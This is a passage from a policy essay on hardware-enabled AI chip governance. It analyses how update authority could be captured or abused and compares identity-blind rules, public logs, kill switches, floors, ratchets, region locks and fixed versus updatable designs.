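A statute could at least make compulsion visible by requiring the government to publish any order to sign before it takes effect. It could also give every holder the right to contest the order, and make the order void if the holders didn't receive the full text of the update. Secret orders and private threats would remain a danger. The root key's crypto officers are publicly known, which makes them easier to pressure. Anonymous holders would be harder to threaten, but the public couldn't check whether five of the seven worked for the same official.

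## Can chips refuse rules that single someone out?

Dividing the signing keys makes update authority harder to misuse, but a chip will still accept whatever enough key holders sign. Designers could also restrict what a validly signed update can do. A chip that couldn't apply a rule to only one particular owner would protect that owner from being singled out, even if every key holder worked for the same official.

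No existing chip can refuse rules that single someone out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* notes that most mechanisms for enforcing rules in hardware are still policy proposals, without designs that an engineer could build. This section therefore describes how such chips would work in principle.

### A formal test

Let R(d, w) be the answer that chip d gives when someone asks it to run workload w. The chip might run the job, block it, or run it slowly. A rule is identity-blind if

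R(d, w) = R(d′, w)

for every pair of chips d and d′ and every workload w.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run passes this test, because chips count operations the same way whoever owns them. An operating license fails it, because the same job would run on a licensed chip and stop on an unlicensed one. Secretly extending an old ruleset for favored chips also fails, because those chips would allow runs that others block. The equation therefore has to hold at every moment, so all chips must switch to a new ruleset at the same time.

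Petrie and colleagues expect a ruleset, unlike a license, to be generally the same for everyone. But that depends on what the signers approve. If the guarantee processor runs general-purpose code, a ruleset could have it check its serial number against a list of chips owned by particular companies and slow those chips down.

### Building the test into the chip

The most direct protection is to keep the rules from reading a chip's identifiers. A governed chip needs an identity key for attestation and for encrypted links with its neighbors, but designers could store the key where the rules can't read it. The rules would receive only a fixed list of inputs, such as the number of operations and the number of linked chips. This is more reliable than inspecting each ruleset for hidden discrimination, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program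 treats all chips alike. Individual chips also differ slightly in speed and error rates, which could identify them, so the inputs would have to be coarse enough to hide those differences.

A chip could also refuse any update that hasn't appeared in a public log. Browsers do this with the certificates that identify websites, and Chrome has required it for new ones since 2018. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single hash that covers the whole log. Whoever sends a chip an update includes the hashes needed to connect that update to the top hash. For a log with a million entries this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which the guarantee processor could check almost instantly.

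A compulsory log would solve a problem that Petrie and Aarne raise. Signers can easily prove that they signed an update by showing it, but proving that they didn't sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds their private key. If chips accept only logged updates, a secret extension won't work, and an official who wants to favor one company has to do so in a log that anyone can search.

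Publishing an abusive rule exposes it but doesn't stop it. The log's operator could also help a captor by showing one version of the log to some chips and another to the public. Requiring several independent organizations to sign the log's top hash would guard against this, but then any one of them could hold up updates.

Davidad wants chip owners to be able to trust that the hardware will restrict them only under publicly disclosed policies. He makes an exception for confidential data used in security evaluations, which is reasonable because developers could train their models to pass a published test. But a hidden test could contain a question that only one company's model fails. Putting a hash of the test in the log would prove that everyone faced the same questions, though outsiders still couldn't read them.

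Anonymous attestation would hide the owner from the authority. A chip would prove that it was one of many genuine chips running a given ruleset, without revealing which one. Security modules in personal computers have supported a version of this for about two decades. Petrie and colleagues apply a similar idea to location checks. A chip contacts a trusted landmark without identifying itself, so the landmark can't ignore particular chips. They concede that the authority could refuse to answer anyone who stays anonymous. The network address of a building with 100,000 chips would also reveal much about their owner.

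Davidad proposes instead that satellites continuously broadcast signed signals. A data center would pick them up with an antenna and pass them to its chips over a one-way link. Since the chips never send a request, nobody can refuse one.

### Buterin's switch

The strictest identity-blind design comes from *d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Industrial-scale AI chips would keep running only if they received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. Buterin would want this only if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak.

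The signatures wouldn't refer to any particular device. In effect, the bodies would sign a statement such as "chips may run in week 14", and a copy of it would work on every chip. Buterin says there would be no practical way to authorize one device without authorizing all the others. He contrasts this with shutdowns ordered by law, which he thinks could easily end up exempting militaries and others.

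In the notation above, R depends only on the date, not on the chip or the workload, so whoever drafts the rule can't use a technical feature to target a rival.

The design has a gap that matters more within a country than between states. If the three bodies gave their signatures privately to a few companies, and those companies kept quiet, everyone else's chips would stop. Buterin suggests an optional remedy, in which chips would require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. This option looks essential for protecting against domestic capture.

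Requiring all three signatures also lets any one body stop every chip by refusing to sign. If a captor had an independent 20% chance of controlling each body, the chance of controlling at least one would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). But the captor's allies would lose the use of their chips too, just as an internet shutdown cuts off a government's own supporters. Allies with many old ungoverned chips would suffer least.

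Because of this neutrality, the switch can't stop a dangerous training run while letting a hospital's scans continue. It is suited to rare emergencies, and Buterin calls it a stopgap because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now.

Davidad suggests a less blunt approach, using tokens similar to taxi medallions. Each token would allow someone to run an advanced AI agent. There might be only 50,000 in the world, and people could bid for and trade them. If any chip accepted any token, a government that disliked a company couldn't easily stop that company from buying tokens from another holder. But rich companies could hoard tokens, and whoever issued the first batch could give it to friends.

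### Rules that find their target anyway

Most safety rules have to depend on the workload, so a drafter can single out a company by basing a rule on features that only its work has. Aarne and Petrie see no clear mechanism that could ensure fully neutral rules.

The formal test catches a rule that reads the type of chip if the job can run on both types. But a program compiled for Google's chips won't run on Nvidia's, so if w is that program, there is no Nvidia chip to compare, and a rule against the program passes. Designers might also have to let rules differ by chip type for legitimate reasons, such as counting operations correctly on chips that use different numerical precision.

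A limit on cluster size is a subtler way to single out a developer. Suppose three developers each plan a training run of 10²⁷ operations, and an update forbids linking more than 100,000 chips in one run.

| Developer | Chips | Useful operations per second, per chip | Days needed before the rule | Days needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 72 | 72 |
| B | 60,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 77 | 77 |
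| C | 160,000 | 10¹⁵ | 72 | 116 |

The rule refers only to the number of linked chips and produces the same result on every device, so it passes the formal test. Yet it affects only C, which uses more and slower chips than A. C has no more computing power than A, but must idle 60,000 chips and finish about six weeks late. The drafter could say that very large clusters deserve caution, and many people would agree.

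Someone could hide an exemption inside an identity-blind rule. Suppose the rule blocks every run above 10²⁶ operations unless the input includes a number whose hash matches a value in the ruleset. All chips would respond identically to the same input, but only the drafter's friend would have the number. A careful reader of the public log would notice the odd hash, unless the ruleset also contained hundreds of hashes for approved models. Petrie and colleagues suggest that particular training runs might need an authority's signature. This creates a similar opening, because it ties the license to a piece of work rather than a device.

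### Testing for unequal effects

American employment law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose hiring requirements applied to everyone but excluded far more Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job. The employer's intent didn't matter. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of an adverse effect.

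A chip regulator could compare how much of their former speed different developers keep under a new rule. In the example, A and B keep 100% and C keeps 62.5%, well below four-fifths. The regulator would then have to explain the rule and show that no fairer rule would achieve the same purpose. Here it could use a fairer rule that limits a cluster's total speed instead of its number of chips.

Failing the test shouldn't automatically block a rule. There are only a few leading developers, and safety may require a limit that affects only the largest. The test is more useful for requiring an explanation that a court can examine.

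Deciding who would run the test is harder. The regulator would have the data, but it would be checking its own conduct. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement based on unequal effects, which shows how easily an administration can set aside a test it runs. An auditor who reports to Congress, or an expert appointed by a judge, would be less exposed to such interference if the law gave them access to developers' records.

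The hardware could reduce the amount of confidential data they need. For two weeks before a rule took effect, chips could run it in a trial mode that records what it would block without blocking anything. Each developer's chips would then attest to a single figure, the percentage of its work that the rule would have blocked. The trial would probably catch a rule like the one that hit C, but it would miss a rule aimed at a model that nobody had begun training, and a developer could exaggerate the rule's burden on it by running unusual jobs during the trial. Chips shouldn't require the results before accepting an update, because any developer could then block every rule by declining to report.

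### Rules about future rules

Aarne and Petrie consider letting a ruleset restrict what later rulesets may contain. If this worked, states might accept majority voting, since the majority couldn't turn the rules against one of them. But Aarne and Petrie conclude that it would be technically challenging, and they find it hard to specify in precise technical terms that future rulesets shouldn't favor or harm particular states.

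In C's case, whether the cluster rule was unfair depended on which chips each company owned and what it planned to do with them, and the guarantee processor has neither piece of information. A programmer can write code that blocks access to a serial number, but can't write a similar check that blocks rules from putting a company at a disadvantage.

Numbers are easier to restrict. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a parameter within a specified range could need fewer signatures than changing the whole system. A ruleset could then be a fixed program with a few adjustable numbers, such as the training limit, each with a minimum and a maximum. Petrie and Aarne add that a firm commitment never to issue certain updates would need a part of the guarantee logic that nobody can modify. Restricting updates in these ways makes the rules less flexible, and flexibility was the main reason for making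 them updatable. A risk discovered in 2029 might call for a limit that none of the adjustable numbers covers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends a more political kind of restraint. It proposes starting with three minimal rules, one of which requires chips to attest to their compliance at regular intervals, and adding more only through a multilateral process with civil liberties safeguards. That is a reasonable start, but it restrains signers only as long as they respect the process.

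### A floor and a ceiling

Some limits restrain an abusive signer even if no one judges the signer's motives. The best known is the baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights.

Petrie and colleagues describe two versions. One would always allow any computation on a cluster that is small enough and has a slow enough connection to the outside world. If the limit were 64 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second as assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost 50 years, so a developer whose licenses had lapsed couldn't train a leading model. But 64 H100s have about five terabytes of fast memory, enough to run a model with a few trillion parameters. The developer could divide its 100,000 chips into about 1,560 such clusters and keep serving customers, and the income might keep it in business until a court ruled.

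The other version would permanently allow specific workloads that an authority had signed as safe, such as running a well-known model with its safeguards on. Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities signed most popular models and common simulations, most chips that serve customers could run without a license, and only people developing new AI would have to apply for one. The cluster-size floor is better for preventing capture because it needs nobody's approval, whereas an authority that signs workloads can approve a friend's model and delay a rival's.

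Nobody can force owners to update a baseline ruleset, so any loophole in it is permanent. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later, and nobody could revoke its approval.

Petrie and Aarne describe a third kind of floor, in which a chip always keeps some fraction of its normal speed. Adding a ceiling makes this more useful because the two together limit how much faster a favored company's chips can run than a rival's. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, a signed license sets a computation budget, and the hardware enforces a maximum that no license can exceed. If f is the lowest speed a chip can be reduced to and Γ is the highest speed a license can allow, the favored company's chips can run at most Γ/f times as fast as a rival's identical chips. With a floor at 25% of full speed and a ceiling at 100%, the ratio is 4, and raising the floor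 to 80% with the same ceiling reduces it to 1.25.

The same minimum speed also protects someone who really is building something dangerous. At 25% of full speed, a 90-day run still finishes in 360 days. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous minimum would make the mechanism of little use for governance, while a very low one would be almost the same as having none.

### Ratchets and speed limits

Under a ratchet, rules can only become looser. Aarne and Petrie observe that the simplest ratchet is to have no forced updates, because owners will then install only updates that give them more options. Owners wouldn't have to worry that a later update would make their chips report to someone.

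A ratchet is compatible with expiry only if the chip is no more restricted after its ruleset lapses than before. Under a ratchet, regulators also couldn't tighten a rule after new evidence of danger, or make owners fix a security flaw. A fixed limit on computation would weaken as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow what had once required 8 × 10²⁶.

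Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ratchet might still make sense after a major AI incident. New chips could start with a ban on all workloads above a moderate size, and regulators would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Within a country, though, someone who captured the update authority could grant exceptions to some companies and not others, so a ratchet protects companies from capture only if it starts from permissive rules.

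Limiting how fast the rules can tighten is a compromise. Suppose a chip accepts one cut of at most 20% in the training limit every 90 days. The first cut would lower a limit of 10²⁶ operations to 8 × 10²⁵. The cluster of 10,000 chips described at the start performs 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run already under way could still finish. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would take eleven cuts, the last 900 days after the first. That gives a targeted company time to sue, change its plans or wait for an election. But a patient administration could make 17 cuts in four years and lower the limit to about 2 × 10²⁴.

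The cap has to cover definitions as well as numbers. Otherwise a signer could leave the limit alone and change how chips count operations. In the earlier example, such a change made the mixture-of-experts run look eight times as large. The counting method would therefore need to be in the part of the code that is hardest to modify.

Caps also slow the response to real emergencies. Davidad wants rules to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities can respond to an AI catastrophe. One compromise would be to allow fast updates only if they slow every chip equally, as Buterin's switch would, and to require the slow procedure for any rule that distinguishes between workloads. Someone who captured the update authority then couldn't quickly slow their rivals' chips without also slowing their allies'.

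### Region locks and stolen chips

A region lock puts a chip into a restricted mode if the chip can't confirm that it is in a permitted area. The lock can work without device identities, using anonymous requests or Davidad's satellite signals. If a landmark stopped responding, every chip that depended on it would be affected. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could trust landmarks run by several states, so that no single state could disable the chips this way.

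A rule can also single out a company by its location. Location checks are typically precise only to about the size of a country, according to Petrie and colleagues, but a landmark close to a data center can make them much more precise. A permitted area that excluded one industrial park would single out one company. The area should therefore be a whole country, fixed in the hardware, although a company that lawfully moved its chips abroad would then need someone's permission to use them.

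The main drawback of identity-blind chips is that nobody can disable only the stolen or smuggled ones. By the earlier estimates, about 120,000 of the world's roughly 20 million chips may have been smuggled through Malaysia. If a switch like Buterin's governed all 20 million, stopping the smuggled chips would also stop about 166 others for each one.

O'Gara and colleagues hope that location attestation could show where smuggled chips are and allow someone to deactivate those in export-controlled countries. Companies could then keep selling to countries that smugglers move chips through. A region lock could do much of this without identities, because a chip taken to a forbidden country would stop working by itself. The lock couldn't stop a thief who stayed inside the permitted area, a front company there, or a developer who had failed a safety audit. It also wouldn't help if an attacker had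 extracted a chip's secret key and was using it to make false attestations.

Lawmakers might therefore want a small exception, such as a public list of stolen chips that could be disabled without changing the rules for any others. To prevent abuse, the hardware could limit additions to the list to 0.1% of all chips a year, or 20,000 chips out of 20 million. At that rate, disabling the 120,000 smuggled chips would take six years. A captor could use one year's quota to disable a fifth of a rival's 100,000 chips. The rival would at least see its serial numbers on the list and could go to court that day, unlike a company whose license renewal is late. But a quota small enough to be harmless to a single developer would be too small to do much about smuggling.

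## Would chips with fixed rules be safer?

Quotas, speed limits and public logs restrain the people who can change a chip's rules. A simpler approach is to build chips whose rules nobody can change. The manufacturer would put the rules into circuits or read-only memory, and the chip could not accept updates.

The argument for fixed rules is that chips that accept no updates can't be given abusive ones, even by someone who gets a valid signature by firing an official, bribing a signer or stealing a key. A fixed rule also never needs renewing, so nobody can coerce chip owners by refusing to sign a renewal. Buyers can read the rule before they pay, and outside experts can study one small program for years instead of a new ruleset every three months.

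Fixed rules protect owners only from abuse through the chips themselves. Someone who would have abused the update authority could still send the police after an owner or delay an export license. The drawbacks of fixing a rule depend on which rule the manufacturer chooses.

### Limiting the links between chips

The chips training a leading model constantly exchange results. Under one proposal, the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a small group of chips, called a pod, that can communicate quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests speeds above 400 gigabits per second inside the pod and about 1 megabit per second outside it.

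Suppose a pod training a trillion-parameter model must send the other pods one byte per parameter after a training step. Sending those 8 × 10¹² bits would take 20 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The pod could still serve customers over the slower link, which could carry about 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second at four bytes per token.

The limit applies equally to every owner and requires no reports, so someone who seized control of it would have little to exploit. But it can't govern what happens inside one pod, such as running a dangerous model that already exists. Sastry and colleagues also warned that it could hurt other kinds of work.

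Broken chips are a practical problem because the pod accepts only its original members. If 5% of chips fail each year, 96% of 64-chip pods will lose at least one chip in the first year, and the average pod will lose about 12 in four years. Someone could authorize replacements, but that person would be a signer whom others could capture.

Developers are also learning to train over slow links. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), DeepMind researchers achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. In the example, sending a hundredth of the data would cut each exchange from 93 days to 22 hours. That is probably still too slow, but another hundredfold reduction would cut it to 13 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that an attacker might need to tamper with only a few devices and use them to carry averaged results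 between pods.

### Locking chips to a country

A fixed location lock would let chips work only in countries on a permanent list. Every developer's chips would behave alike inside a permitted country, which leaves little room for domestic abuse but means the lock can't govern anything a domestic developer builds. It also doesn't stop a foreign company from renting chips there over the internet.

The list can be permanent, but somebody still has to run the servers or satellites that the chips use to determine their location, and that operator could shut them down. If a thief copied a server's signing key, a machine near the smuggled chips could impersonate that server. A completely fixed chip would have to accept the stolen key permanently, because its keys couldn't be replaced the way ICANN can replace the internet's root key.

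Foreign policy also changes faster than hardware. Chips built to enforce the country groups in the AI Diffusion Rule would still be enforcing them, although the administration abandoned the rule within months.

### Chips that can only report

A verification-only chip could show a regulator that a training run was over the legal limit, but the regulator would have to go to court to stop it. In the earlier example, a cluster of 10,000 chips needed 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who received weekly reports would know about the run months before it reached that total.

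Aarne and Petrie worry that such chips make agreements between states fragile, because if an agreement collapsed, everyone could immediately start using unrestricted chips for forbidden work. This risk matters less within a country, where the government has police and courts to enforce the limit.

Building a chip that can report but not restrict is harder than it sounds. An essay for the think tank IFP by a contributor to the flexHEG reports calls for the interlock design, in which a guarantee processor sits in the accelerator's data path and so can also block the data. Designers might instead give the processor a copy of the data and no circuit for stopping anything, but it would then be harder to prove that the copy was complete.

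Updates to a chip's ordinary firmware could also change its rules. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a design for operating licenses that a firmware update could add to existing chips, perhaps within a year, if the chips have certain fairly common security features. One update could therefore turn a chip sold as verification-only into one that needs a license to operate. The verification-only promise holds only if the owner can refuse new firmware without losing the use of the chip.

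Reports from chips can be enough to exclude people. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for research could share advanced models only with chips that can prove they run recent firmware. An excluded chip would keep working, but its owner would have no up-to-date models to run on it.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the startup code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. The code was in read-only memory, so nobody could repair the millions of consoles already sold, and owners could use the flaw to run any software they liked.

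A similar flaw in a fixed AI chip might let owners ignore the rule, or it might block legitimate work, such as a climate simulation that the chip misclassifies as AI training, and no one could correct the error. The worst flaw for domestic competition would be one that a single company discovered and kept secret. That company could train without limits while its rivals stayed bound by the rule. Publishing the flaw would free the rivals too, but it would not restore the rule. IFP's essay lists secure updates as a requirement partly because of such newly discovered weaknesses.

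A mistake in verification-only chips does less damage. Their reports may be false, and officials may accuse the wrong company, but the chips keep running.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on earlier studies to estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then after t years a fixed limit allows a capability that would have needed aᵗ times as much computation at the start. For example, if efficiency triples each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations on a two-year-old chip allows a capability that would have needed 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the chip was new.

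| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 times (low end) | 1.5 times the limit | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 81 times |
| 6.75 times (high end) | 6.8 times | 46 times | about 2,100 times |

*The Closing Window* cites estimates as high as 60 times a year, which would make the limit 3,600 times weaker after two years.

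A cap on the number of chips erodes in the same way. The 64-chip cluster described earlier would need almost 50 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. With algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year, in a little under five years it could do the equivalent of that run in 90 days. If the chips in new pods also became 1.5 times as fast each year, the rate *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives for growth in computing power per dollar, this would take about three and a half years.

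These figures may be too pessimistic for very small clusters. Past algorithmic progress has mostly favored large training runs, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), so small runs may have gained less. But the paper also suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up, and that they might get better at small runs if computing power were scarce, as it would be under a strict cap on clusters. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) does report a 50-fold fall in the computation that the smallest models need to score 15% on a difficult multiple-choice test. But most questions on that test have ten options, so 15% is not much better than guessing.

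A fixed limit also becomes too strict for the leading developers. The largest training runs have grown about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a limit set at ten times the size of today's largest run would stop the leaders in about 17 months. By then, runs under the limit would produce models that once needed far more computation. The EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, faces pressure in both directions. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that number to 10²⁶, while *The Closing Window* argues that limits meant to stop dangerous models have to come down as algorithms improve. Officials can change the Act's number, unlike a limit fixed in a chip.

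Companies can also design around a fixed limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia and others sold China slightly slower chips with "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The government rewrote its rule a year later, which it couldn't have done if the rule had been fixed in the chips.

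Designers could build the adjustment in by having the chip divide its own limit by three every year without anyone's signature, but nobody could then correct the schedule if algorithms improved at a different rate. After two years, the limit would have fallen from 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. That would be almost four times stricter than intended if algorithms had improved by a factor of 1.54 a year, and five times looser than intended if they had improved by a factor of 6.75 a year.

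### Capturing the design

Someone who wants to abuse a fixed rule has to influence it before the chips ship. A vendor, for example, could press for a maximum pod size that matches the servers it already sells. If it succeeded, no later administration could change the rule, and the vendor would keep its advantage for the life of the chips.

The designer might also hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers later learned that the agency's changes to DES had strengthened it against one kind of attack, although its short key remained a weakness. The US standards agency eventually withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG, and software makers could replace it, but owners of fixed chips would have no way to remove such a flaw.

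Aarne and Petrie suggest that groups that distrust each other should design the hardware together and justify every choice in detail. Within a country, these could include rival chip makers, both political parties and civil liberties organizations. They would have to do this only once per design, so they could do it slowly and in public.

Fixing the rules on today's chips would not stop a later government from requiring manufacturers to build updatable ones. The stock of AI chips grows so quickly that updatable chips could make up most of it within a year or two of going on sale. Including design work, though, the change would probably take longer than one presidential term. A government could also use export controls to encourage the change. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes expanding export controls only for chips without approved security features,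 which might include offline licensing. A vendor that wanted foreign sales might then drop its fixed design without being ordered to. Either way, the government would have to announce the change, and opponents would have time to stockpile older chips, sue or win an election.

### When each design is the better choice

The table compares fixed and verification-only chips with loosening-only ones, which use the ratchet described earlier, and with fully updatable ones.

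| Design | Exposure to capture | Response to new dangers | Consequences of a bug | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Once, when someone designs the chip | None on chips already sold | Lasts as long as the chip | Only by replacing the chip |
| Verification only | Misuse of reports, but no power to stop chips | Through laws, courts and police | False reports; chips keep running | A new law can end the reporting |
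| Loosening only | Selective exemptions, if the rules start strict | Can't tighten | Signers can fix a rule that blocks too much, but not force owners to close a loophole | A relaxation is permanent once owners install it |
| Fully updatable | For as long as the keys work | Days, if the signers agree | Signers can patch it, but a flaw in the signature check could expose every chip at once | Easy, unless a captor replaces the signers |

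Most researchers in this field favor updatable chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the design, asks for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". The think tank CNAS (2024) wants a dedicated security module that enforces operating licenses. The case for updatable chips is strongest if a new danger could appear faster than new chips could reach data centers, and if the signers are independent of each other. Both papers focus mainly on owners who evade the rules, so they cover signers who abuse them in less depth.

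Supporters of fixed sets mostly want to prevent large training runs or enforce export controls, and they like that data centers could adopt fixed sets quickly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends them only alongside mechanisms that track total computation. As protection against capture, a fixed rule makes most sense when it concerns something that changes slowly, such as the country a chip is in, and when a mistake would be tolerable for the several years the chip stays in use.

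Aarne and Petrie think verification-only chips would probably make agreements between states more stable, because if one side cheated, the other could respond at once instead of remaining bound by its own chips. Domestically, these chips suit a country whose courts can act on a report before a training run finishes. They would be a poor choice if a forbidden computation took hours instead of months, or if no judge would stop officials from punishing a company that refused to report.

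A loosening-only chip is better if the rules start out permissive and owners mainly fear that a later government will tighten them.
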